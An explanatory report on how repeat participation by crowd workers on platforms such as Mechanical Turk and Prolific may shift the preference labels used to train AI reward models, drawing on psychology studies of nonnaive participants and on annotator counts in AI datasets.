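# How repeat participation by crowd workers shifts the preference labels used to train AI

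## Preference labels and the people who give them

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one of two AI outputs is better than the other. Developers train models on large numbers of these labels so that the models produce more of what people say they prefer. Many of the people who give these labels are crowd workers, who do paid tasks on online platforms, and many of those workers have done similar tasks before. Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that earlier participation can change how a person answers, but their measurements of the change, made in many settings, have given mixed results. Few studies have measured it directly in AI preference labels, so much of what we can say about it there is inferred from psychology and survey research.

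### From a choice to a reward model

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical comparison task. An annotator (a worker who provides labels for AI training or evaluation) reads a short Python problem, such as generating the Fibonacci numbers, and sees two programs that solve it but differ in one respect. For example, snippet A might have more comments than snippet B, and a note on the screen points this out. The annotator answers on a six-point scale from 0, "strongly prefer snippet A", to 5, "strongly prefer snippet B", with no midpoint, so every answer favours one snippet. Of the 73 annotators, 27 each made this kind of judgement about 176 times and the other 46 about 89 times, for a total of roughly 8,800 judgements.

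To train on these answers, a developer would usually store each one as a triple: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The triple leaves out who the annotator was and how strongly they felt. In most pipelines, both responses come from the language model the developer is trying to improve, rather than from a designed pair like this one.

Developers then use the triples in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. Finally, they let the language model generate outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Annotators don't judge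 the outputs in this last step, because the reward model takes their place.

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, each a single number for how good the output is. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The formula also works in reverse, so if 70 of 100 annotators choose the commented snippet, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

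The developer trains the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded comparison is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). It is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred output 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred output 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends the formula because it gives a simple loss, and does not claim that it captures every source of variation in preferences.

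The basic formula leaves out the annotator's history. The reward r depends only on the prompt and the output, so a label from someone's first comparison counts the same as a label from their 176th.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says it mostly deals with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These usually have no answer key, so a gradual change in the judges is hard to notice. Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the issue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the labels in one step, uses the same formula with an implicit reward difference in place of an explicit one.

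### Who does the labelling

For most of the past two decades, the best-known source of such judgements was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace launched in 2005. Clients posted small jobs, such as labelling data, transcribing audio or answering surveys, and approved workers chose among them, often for a few cents each. Amazon reported more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries in its documentation, but nobody outside the company knows how many were still active at the end. AI laboratories and psychologists both built datasets on it, and the subjects of most of the older experiments on repeat participation were recruited there.

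Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, the date it had set in a notice on the site's homepage. The notice gave no reason beyond an "assessment". According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, the company had stopped accepting new customers a month before the announcement, and a worker organiser said that many workers had already left for competing platforms. The older findings describe a marketplace that no longer exists, but a worker who changes platforms can look new to the next client despite having years of practice.

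Much academic recruitment now runs through research panels, the most prominent being Prolific. Panels hold background information on their members, which researchers use to choose whom to invite. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put Prolific's active pool at about 102,000 people in the United States, 53,500 in Britain and 12,800 in Canada. These pools are small for the number of studies that draw on them, and some members take part very often. The 408 workers whose records the team examined had made an average of about 1,750 eligible submissions each in a little over three years.

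Prolific also supplies participants to AI developers, for whom experience is a selling point. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew its 424 participants from the platform's "AI taskers", a pool that Prolific had prequalified for experience in model evaluation, testing and alignment. A psychologist worried about nonnaivety, the field's term for prior exposure to the same or a similar task, would want to exclude such people.

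Much commercial labelling goes to managed workforces instead. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit contractors, assign them to projects and sell the results to AI companies. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each on average. The best-paid workers are experts such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, whose rates reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The experiments on repeat participation mostly involved people who answered short surveys for small sums, so their results may not apply to a lawyer contracted to grade legal answers.

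### What counts as contamination

Repeat participation contaminates a preference label when the label reflects what the annotator learned from earlier tasks as well as the two outputs on the screen. This can happen even when the annotator is careful and honest. For example, someone who has judged a hundred pairs of programs may have decided that the version with more comments is better, and may apply that rule to a pair where someone new to the task would have found the comments a nuisance.

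That learning can come about in three ways. The annotator may have seen the same item before, here the same two Fibonacci programs, and may repeat the earlier choice from memory or correct it after further thought. More often, the annotator has done the same type of task with different material and has formed a routine, a guess about what the client wants, or a standard of comparison based on the earlier outputs. An annotator who has never done the task may also have heard about it from other workers. Workers do have ways to share information. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that Amazon showed its closure notice to only a fraction of workers, and that most of those she encountered learned the news from one another through worker groups and forums. That news was about the platform, so her account does not show that workers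 also share the content of tasks.

A client can keep workers from seeing the same item twice by checking their ID numbers against a list of past participants. This check prevents little of the contamination from similar tasks that other clients ran, and none of the contamination from forum posts.

Fatigue and inattention also degrade labels, and their effects are easy to confuse with those of a long work history. Fatigue lowers the quality of judgements during a session but goes away with rest, whereas most of what an annotator has learned will still be there the next week. Inattention means choosing without properly reading the outputs, which a newcomer can do as easily as a veteran. What survey researchers call context effects, where the previous item pulls a judgement towards itself or pushes it away, are a borderline case because they are a short-lived kind of exposure. *Human-Centered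 Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommends randomising the order of items across annotators to deal with them.

Workers who pass the question to a chatbot are a separate problem, because the label is not the worker's judgement. Sehgal and colleagues linked the 408 workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on Prolific and found ChatGPT assistance in 1% of them. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers, the format of a preference label, so the problem is not limited to essay questions. The team found no association between assistance and the number of submissions a worker made per day, which is some reason to treat chatbot use and heavy participation as different things. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed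 to share their records, and the team did not see their use of other chatbots.

Mechanical Turk looked far worse in its last years. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The groups were small, and the flags relied on signs such as pasted text, which don't prove chatbot use. Still, the gap is wide enough that the date of a Mechanical Turk study matters. Before chatbots were common, a difference between experienced and new workers there could be evidence of the effect of experience, but by 2025 it could just as well have come from chatbot use.

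### The assumption at risk

Training on preference labels makes sense if each label is a noisy measurement of an annotator's stable preference for one output over another, because the errors cancel when a developer pools enough labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this assumption is reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their attitudes hold steady over time and across contexts, and the interface does not distort their answers. They acknowledge that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when one response is clearly better.

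In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, researchers looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. The exchanges were identical in 44 of those 136 pairs. One annotator saw "Hello" followed by the chatbot's routine offer of help three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ratings this far apart are hard to explain as measurement error around a stable opinion.

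Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies, though it may well explain some. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary systematically with the wording and content of the prompt.

These findings show that some judgements are unstable enough for experience to change, but they do not demonstrate that it does. Asking a person to rate the same item twice cannot settle the question by itself, because a different second rating could reflect either an inconsistent opinion or something the person learned from seeing the item the first time. Telling these apart requires knowing whether ratings move in a common direction as people gain experience, and the data for that are mostly missing. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they could find similar prompts rated by the same person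 in them. They note that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing information needed for such a check.

The direction in which experience shifts annotators' labels matters most. If experienced annotators all move the same way, say towards commented code or longer answers, collecting more labels from them only makes the developer more certain of the shifted answer, and the reward model learns the shift along with the preference. A developer could average out the errors by buying more labels if experience only made annotators more erratic.

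### Whose judgement the label should record

Whether a label is contaminated depends on whose judgement the developer wanted. Survey researchers use the term "target population" for the group that a sample is supposed to represent. Eckman and colleagues ask people who collect training data, "But what is the 'target population' for data labeling?" The question often has no explicit answer. According to Eckman and colleagues, machine-learning researchers typically do not correct for unrepresentative annotators. A common design collects about three labels for each of thousands of items, which is too few for each item's annotators to represent a population.

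*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a single score that depends on who was in the sample and on how the model and its loss combined their choices, rather than a general human preference. If experienced workers supply most of the labels, the score mostly reflects their preferences.

Whether that is a fault depends on the product. A company building a tutor for people who have never programmed wants to know which of the two Fibonacci programs a beginner finds clearer, and an annotator on the 176th pair is a poor substitute for a beginner. A company building an assistant for professional engineers may want an annotator who has read hundreds of such programs and is no longer misled by tidy comments on bad code. If practice does improve judgement in that way, the naive worker's label is wrong. Some clients deliberately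 give annotators exposure. Eckman and colleagues list it as good practice to make annotators pass a set of items with known answers before they start, which teaches them the client's standard.

Psychologists rarely have to decide how to treat prior exposure. An experiment on how people respond to an unfamiliar puzzle needs people who haven't seen it before, so prior exposure is a defect almost by definition. For preference labels, the same exposure can be a defect, a qualification or some of each, and a developer cannot tell which without defining the target population.

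## How often the same workers return

Workers on Mechanical Turk had often taken part in similar experiments before, because a small share of workers did much of the work. By default, the platform stopped a worker from taking the same posted task twice, but it treated a slightly altered version of an experiment as a new task. Psychologists who ran many similar studies could therefore recruit the same people repeatedly.

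Paolacci and Chandler (2014) report in *Inside the Turk* that about 10% of the workers in records they pooled with several collaborators had completed 41% of the tasks. The records covered 16,408 submissions to 132 academic studies by 7,498 workers. The average worker made just over two submissions, while the busiest 1%, about 75 people, made 11% of the total, or roughly 24 each. These counts exclude work for other laboratories, so they understate the workers' experience.

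The team also surveyed 300 workers in the United States. Many remembered taking part in well-known experiments, such as the ultimatum game (one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split) and trolley problems (moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several). The busiest workers were the most likely to remember them. The busiest 10% from the pooled records also made up about a quarter of the survey's respondents, even though the team posted the survey from a new account that no worker could have been following.

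Hearsay seems to have been a much smaller source of exposure. About a quarter of the respondents knew another worker personally, and 28% read forums or blogs about the platform, but they mostly discussed pay and which clients to trust. Only about 13% of all respondents had ever seen an online discussion of a social science study's contents. In the team's experience, the details that leaked were often trick questions that could cost a worker the payment. Annotators who have to pass a qualification test have a similar reason to ask around, so these figures may not hold for AI labelling.

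### Estimating the size of the pool

How often the same workers return depends partly on how many workers there are. There is no official count of active workers, so researchers borrowed a method from ecology called capture–recapture to estimate the number. The Psychonomic Society's *Catching the same fish twice* explains the method with a lake. Someone catches 50 fish, tags them and puts them back. The next day they catch 40 fish, and 10 have tags. Since a quarter of the second catch is tagged, the 50 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake, which would put the total at around 200.

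In symbols, with samples of size n₁ and n₂ that have m members in common, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Worker ID numbers serve as the tags. If two studies each recruit 1,000 workers and 137 people appear in both, the estimated size of the worker pool is 1,000 × 1,000 / 137, or about 7,300 people.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) arrived at the same figure in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimating that an average laboratory could draw on 7,300 workers in any three months. They used records of 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers at seven laboratories between January 2012 and March 2015. The simple formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two samples, which is clearly false over three years, so they used a more general model that treats each quarter as a new sample and also estimates arrivals and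 departures. About 74% of the workers present in one quarter were still there in the next, so half the pool turned over in roughly seven months.

The seven laboratories drew largely on the same workers. Together they could reach about 11,800 workers per quarter, far fewer than if each had a separate pool of 7,300, and 36% of the workers had done tasks for more than one laboratory.

The estimate also depends on how a laboratory recruits. Stewart and colleagues estimated 3,400 workers when they used only the smallest batches of places and 11,400 when they used only the largest. Two big surveys that ran at the same time in spring 2015 recruited 9,950 and 3,014 workers, with 1,839 in common, for which the formula gives about 16,300. So N is best read as the number of people a given way of recruiting can reach, rather than the total number of workers on the platform.

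### A large platform with a small core

*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger number of workers, based on a direct count. The data came from TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk and had recorded more than 100,000 of them. At least 250,810 workers had completed one or more tasks through TurkPrime. Between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers were active in each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of them were new that year.

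Participation was very uneven. The most experienced 5.7% of workers, fewer than 5,000 people in a typical year, took 42.2% of the tasks, while the least experienced 72.4% took 12.3%. Robinson and colleagues inferred each worker's experience from the strictest entry requirement the worker had met, so they may have counted some experienced workers as beginners.

An example helps reconcile this count with the estimate of 7,300. If two studies each recruit 500 people from 85,000 available workers, and every worker is equally likely to take part, the expected number in both is 500 × 500 / 85,000, or about 3.

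Now suppose that 5.7% of the workers, or 4,845 people, fill 42.2% of the places, which is 211 in each study. The expected overlap within this group is 211² / 4,845, or about 9. The other 80,155 workers fill the remaining 289 places, with an expected overlap of 289² / 80,155, or about 1. The two studies therefore share about 10 people. A researcher using the capture–recapture formula would conclude that the platform had about 25,000 workers instead of 85,000.

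The example assumes that both studies draw on the same fixed pool, that everyone within a group is equally likely to take part, and that joining one study does not affect the chance of joining the other. These assumptions probably understate the overlap. Splitting the workers into the four experience groups that Robinson and colleagues used raises it to about 13. In the survey of 300 workers, 55% kept a list of favourite clients, so a laboratory that ran both studies would probably see more returning workers than two unconnected laboratories that ran one each.

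Uneven participation does not explain the whole gap between 85,000 and 7,300. Stewart and colleagues estimated the pool for a quarter rather than a year, in an earlier period, and for laboratories that restricted who could enter. To test whether very frequent participants were distorting their result, they left out everyone who had appeared in 10 or more of the 13 quarters. The joint estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. This is evidence that a few extremely active workers do not account for the low estimate, though milder differences in activity remain in the data, and no such adjustment can account for workers whom the entry rules excluded.

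An overlap of 10 people in 500 adds up over many studies. After a hundred such studies, the average participant in the next one would have been in about two of them, compared with 0.6 if all workers were equally likely to take part.

### Why participation is so uneven

The simplest explanation is that some people spend more hours on the platform. Some workers treated Mechanical Turk as more or less a full-time job, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that the most experienced were strongly committed to earning money there. But the survey evidence for longer hours is weak, because the busiest workers did not report spending more time on the platform than others. If their reports were accurate, they must have been finding more studies per hour.

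Speed could explain why the same workers keep returning. Mechanical Turk listed the newest tasks first, and Paolacci and Chandler note that participation in a study peaked early, then fell quickly. Experienced workers used browser add-ons that alerted them when a favoured client posted a task. A study with a few hundred places could fill up before occasional workers logged in. Two findings by Stewart and colleagues fit this account. Larger batches reached more people, presumably because the fastest workers left some places unfilled. Higher pay did not enlarge the pool, which they estimated at 6,200 workers for the best-paid quarter of tasks and 8,400 for the worst-paid. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and the well-paid studies may have differed in other ways.

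Most researchers also shut newcomers out by requiring at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, a rule meant to protect data quality. About 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, so the rule barred them however careful they were. Robinson and colleagues consider such sampling practices the biggest cause of the problem. Yet when they planned a test of the rule, they expected that a study with no entry requirements would still fill almost entirely with workers who had done at least 1,000 tasks. If they were right, workers' hours and speed would produce most of the concentration even without the rule.

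Researchers still use these filters on platforms other than Mechanical Turk. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgements about how AI agents handle private information, recruited 599 annotators on Prolific and required each to have an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 200 earlier submissions. Each annotator could complete only one batch of six items, which prevented a few people from dominating the dataset, but the entry requirements meant that all of them were practised participants in online studies.

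### The people behind AI datasets

AI researchers noticed the same unevenness in their own data before preference labels became common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets used to train and test language models, for which workers wrote questions or sentences rather than choosing between outputs. One of 84 workers wrote 24% of the 5,457 science questions in OpenBookQA. Five of 132 workers wrote about 70% of the 11,096 questions in CommonsenseQA. The work was less concentrated in MNLI, where the top five writers produced about 22% of the 402,517 sentence pairs.

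Geva and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on some people's examples could handle other people's. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on all the examples except those by five less productive writers, and compared its accuracy on the held-out examples with that on a random selection of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups of writers they held out. On the other two datasets, it was lower for only half of the groups.

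Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers simply produce harder questions by moving a small part of the most productive writers' examples in each dataset into the training data. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked practice with each writer's style. It hardly changed on MNLI, which they attribute to the dataset's size and more even spread of writers. Annotators who only choose between two outputs add no writing of their own, so the result applies to preference labels only if a person's consistent taste affects the model in the same way as a consistent writing style.

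*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers at Anthropic found that roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of their preference data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations with the model, used them to choose a group of "select" workers, and kept working with that group throughout the project.

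*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by searching the web, used data from 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half of it. If those five also made half of the 21,548 comparisons, they judged an average of more than 2,000 pairs each. At the reported average of ten minutes per pair, that is about 360 hours per person.

Newer datasets vary widely in how many annotators they use. Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 annotators, who rated single responses. Its successor used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions, hired through the vendors Scale AI and Translated, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Meta's Community Alignment dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, as described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic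 Monoculture*. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the size of the annotator pool behind MultiPref, a public 2024 dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair.

Some projects still use small pools of people. In one, described in *The urban right to AI* (2026), the eighteen participants compared tens of thousands of pairs of images over five two-week rounds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people judge how well chatbots use what they remember about a user, but each person had only a little work to do.

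| Source | Annotators | Labels | Average per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The urban right to AI* | 18 | 42,235 comparisons | about 2,350 |
| *WebGPT* | 56 | 27,757 comparisons and demonstrations | about 500 |
| *HelpSteer* | about 200 | 37,120 rated responses | about 190 |
| *ResponseRank*, on MultiPref | 227 | about 41,800 judgements | about 180 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | about 65 |
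| Wang and colleagues | over 6,400 | at least 121,000 judgements | about 20 to 30 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87 | 821 judgements | about 9 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 | six items per person | 6 |

The averages can hide large differences between workers. The top five contractors for *WebGPT* must have supplied nearly 2,800 items each, more than five times the average. In Community Alignment, by contrast, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, almost the same as the average, so a few heavy contributors cannot be pulling the average up. The busiest person held 249 conversations, which at the typical rate is about 640 comparisons, or less than 0.3% of the dataset. Developers can evidently collect a large preference dataset without depending on a few people.

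A worker who gave few labels in one dataset may still have a lot of experience. A contractor who gave 20 labels for HelpSteer3 may have given thousands on other Scale AI projects, and the annotators for *PrivacyAlign* had each made at least 200 submissions elsewhere. The averages in the table don't include work on other projects.

### Where the figures stop

Even for public datasets, outsiders often cannot tell how many labels each worker gave. Wang and colleagues break their annotators down by country, but not by number of labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of crowd workers' and experts' judgements, notes that HelpSteer2, the second dataset in Nvidia's series, does not identify its annotators. It also notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's separate labels. Without identifiers, outsiders cannot tell whether a thousand labels came from one person or a thousand.

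For the most widely used models, there is usually no public labelling data to examine. Lambert describes the industry's RLHF work as closed. Public datasets may be a poor guide to industry practice, because researchers who plan to publish have reasons to recruit broadly that a company on a deadline may not share. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question in the field. Answering it for a commercial model would require knowing who gave each label and in what order, and only the developer and its vendors can keep those records.

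## What repeat participation does to experimental results

An exposure effect is the change in a person's answers caused by earlier participation. The most direct way to measure it is to give the same people the same task twice. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues did this with 12 tasks from Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015). People who had done the tasks online for Many Labs did them all again a few days, a week or a month later.

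The effects were weaker the second time. Psychologists often express the strength of an effect as Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

The effect size d is the difference between the average answers in an experiment's two conditions, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average d fell from 0.82 to 0.63, a drop of 23%, when people took part repeatedly. Because the number of participants an experiment needs grows with 1/d², this drop raises that number by about two-thirds. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an experiment needs about 24 people per condition when d is 0.82 and about 40 when d is 0.63.

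The same people took part both times, so the drop cannot have come from one kind of person staying on the platform while another kind left. It came from a change in how people answered, which they may not have noticed. The Association reports that earlier participation can alter results even when people do not remember it.

### Meeting the other condition

Many psychology experiments show one version of a question to some people and another to the rest. For example, researchers may ask some people whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than 2,000 feet and others whether it is higher or lower than 45,000 feet, then ask everyone to estimate its height. People who saw the larger number tend to give larger estimates. When Chandler's team brought participants back, some got the version they had seen before and others got the alternative. Effect sizes fell, and they fell most among those who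 switched versions.

One possible reason is that people partly repeat their old answers. Suppose a fraction k of each second answer is carried over from the first, and nothing else changes. People who stay in the same condition then show the original effect, d. Among those who switch, the carried-over part reflects the other version of the question, so the effect shrinks to (1 − 2k) × d. If half of the participants switch, a k of 0.23 would lower the overall average from 0.82 to 0.63, and the effect among switchers would be about 0.44.

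By this arithmetic, a modest amount of carry-over could have produced the whole drop, but this does not prove that it did. Chandler and colleagues describe the reduction as "most pronounced" among people who switched conditions, so those who repeated their own condition apparently lost some of the effect too. Carry-over cannot explain that loss. The team had no direct evidence of a mechanism, but suggested practice, further thought about the question between the two sessions, and a wish to perform in a certain way.

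Chandler's team warned researchers against trying to avoid the problem by asking people whether they have done a task before (quoted in Boyes, 2016, *Does using non-naive participants influence effect size in experiments?*). Such questions missed some of the people who had taken part and failed to identify those whose behaviour had changed the most. Most of the later studies of experience rely on this kind of self-report.

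### What a smaller effect size leaves out

For preference labels, a shift in people's answers matters more than a fall in the effect size d, which doesn't measure that shift directly. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale average 60 in one condition and 43.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20, so d is 0.82. If the averages moved closer together, to a gap of 12.6 points, d would fall to 0.63. It would also fall to 0.63 if both averages stayed the same but answers became more erratic, raising the standard deviation to 26. If experience made everyone answer ten points higher in both conditions, d would stay at 0.82.

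Collecting more labels cannot average out the uniform ten-point rise, and a psychologist looking only at the effect size (d) would miss it. So a drop in effect size is a sign that experience affects responses, but a constant effect size is weaker evidence that it doesn't than it seems.

### Nine effects that did not shrink

Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, ran a similar test and found no decline. They tested nine well-known effects, three each from research on perception and action, memory, and language. In one task, people press a left or right button when a coloured square appears, and respond faster if the square is on the same side of the screen as the button. In another, they study a list of related words and later "recognise" a related word that was never on it.

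The team recruited Mechanical Turk workers and invited them back three or four days later. Half repeated the same version, and the other half did the same task with entirely new stimuli, such as different words. Each experiment ended up with 80 people per group. All nine effects were strong in the first session and appeared again in the second, whether the stimuli were old or new, which made no difference to the results. The team had planned to test whether a 25% reduction in the effects fitted the data better than no reduction, but abandoned the analysis because the effects were, if anything, larger the second time.

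Zwaan and colleagues point to two features their tasks shared. First, the tasks used a within-subjects design, so every participant went through all the conditions. Someone who has done the button task has already seen squares on both sides, so repeating it reveals no new condition. Second, the goal was not obvious to participants. They could see that they were supposed to press a button, but not that the researcher was interested in a difference of a fraction of a second between two kinds of trial. They often responded faster in the second session, so they had learned something, but the difference did not change.

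This account fits both results fairly well. It explains why the nine effects did not change, and the part about design also explains why people in Chandler's study changed most when they met an unfamiliar condition. The team predicted before collecting data that opaque goals would protect their effects, so the explanation wasn't just made to fit the results.

But the two studies differ in other ways that could also explain the contrast. Zwaan and colleagues describe their tasks as "so constraining" that outside influences hardly matter. People can deliberately change their estimate of a mountain's height much more easily than their reaction time. The team also picked effects it already knew were robust. Finding out which feature protects the results would require varying one at a time, for example by running the same judgement task with a within-subjects design and with separate groups.

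The team acknowledges that some workers may also have done similar tasks before the first session. If that experience had already weakened an effect, comparing the two sessions would not reveal it. It seems unlikely to have hidden a large decline in all nine effects, though, given how strong they still were.

### The dispute over intuitive cooperation

Evidence that experience weakens an effect is harder to interpret when the effect itself is in doubt. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people are more generous when they decide quickly. They used a public goods game in which four players each receive some money (40 cents in the later replications) and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only half of each cent they contribute, so each player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others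 do, although all four would double their money if everyone contributed everything. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least ten seconds.

In later studies on Mechanical Turk, the effect faded and then disappeared. Rand and colleagues (2014) suggested that workers had become too experienced. In an April 2013 survey, workers reported having played a median of 10 public goods games. The team also had evidence from a related experiment, in which encouraging players to trust their intuition rather than careful reasoning made them more generous only if they said they had never taken part in such a study. A later study found a similar pattern.

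Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, tested this explanation. They had already failed to find the effect in four experiments, so they repeated the one closest to the original procedure using only naive workers. If experience had been suppressing the effect, it should have reappeared, but it did not. The 38 hurried players gave an average of 19.4 cents and the 36 delayed players gave 21.7 cents, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

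The result counts against the experience explanation, but a sample of 74 people is too small to rule it out. Contributions varied enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 cents more for the delayed players to about 5 cents more for the hurried ones, so naive workers might still give modestly more when hurried. The researchers also excluded 24 people who had missed the time limits. Excluding them can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who struggle to decide in ten seconds may differ in generosity from those who don't.

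Some of these workers may not have been naive. The study was meant for newcomers, but seven of the 109 participants admitted to earlier experience, and Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester removed them. A reviewer suggested that others might have lied. The researchers replied that workers had no reason to, since they would be paid whatever they answered. They added that the objection makes the experience explanation impossible to refute, because participants who say they are naive count as honest if they show the effect and as liars if they don't. This is a good reply to the charge of lying, but people can also forget earlier experience, as Chandler's team warned a year later.

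Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also criticise Rand's measure of experience because it separates only "never" from every other answer. It doesn't record how many games people had played, how long ago, or what they had learned. Many had probably learned little, since only 10% could correctly work out a player's earnings in a simple example after the first experiment. Even when the researchers counted partly correct answers, only 43% understood the rules. Someone who has played ten times without working out the payoffs has not learned that keeping the money earns the most.

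A decline in an effect over the years is weak evidence that exposure caused the decline, because later studies will also tend to report smaller effects if the first study overestimated the effect or found one by chance. Tinghög and colleagues failed three times to reproduce the effect with participants who were presumably naive. A better test would randomly assign new workers to play several public goods games or none, then compare how the two groups respond to time pressure. Without such a test, the dispute provides no usable estimate of how much experience matters.

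### A failed replication about music

Researchers have also cited worker experience to explain other failures to replicate. In 2010, DeVoe and House asked 145 people to listen to a pleasant piece of music. Those who had first calculated their hourly wage enjoyed it less and felt more impatient, unless they were receiving extra pay for listening. In *Time, Money, and Happiness* (2016), Connors, Khamitov and colleagues reported repeating the experiment twice on Mechanical Turk in 2014, using the original materials and samples of 266 and 254 people. Neither attempt reproduced the pattern, and the combined data showed no effect.

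Connors and colleagues considered changes in the worker pool as one possible reason. They cite a finding by Rand's team that by 2013 the median worker had taken part in 300 academic studies, including 20 in the previous week. DeVoe and House responded in 2016 with replications that compared naive and experienced workers. Zwaan and colleagues cite this response among the work suggesting that nonnaive participants contribute to failures to replicate.

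The argument requires a broader kind of exposure than the one Chandler's team studied in 2015. Only three people in each replication said that they had been in a similar study, and the researchers removed them, so any difference would have to come from experience of studies in general. That could plausibly happen if people who do short paid tasks all day already think of their time as money, so that calculating an hourly wage adds nothing new. But experience would then mean a change in outlook produced by the work, and this would not explain the first replication. In that replication, extra pay made no reliable difference to people who had calculated their wage, but it raised average enjoyment from 64 to 74 among those who had multiplied random numbers. If experience had only weakened the effect, the effect should have been small rather than appearing in the other group.

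### Comparing Mechanical Turk with a less experienced pool

In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) compared Mechanical Turk workers with members of Prime Panels, a service that recruits from market-research panels. People on such panels answer many surveys but rarely see the standard materials of psychology experiments. The comparison covered 446 workers and 534 panel members who had passed a short check of their attention and English.

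The workers were much more likely than the panel members to say they had seen the trolley problem before (61% against 11%). They were also more likely to report having seen the "Asian disease" problem (25% against 7%), in which people choose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, and researchers describe the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Hardly anyone in either group remembered the question about Mount Everest.

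In the trolley experiment, researchers ask some people whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and others whether they would push a bystander in front of it to save the five. Most people are willing to divert the trolley but not to push the bystander. The gap in willingness was 58 percentage points among panel members and 48 among Mechanical Turk workers. The gap was smaller among people who said they had seen the problem before, even after the team adjusted for age, education, marital status and race.

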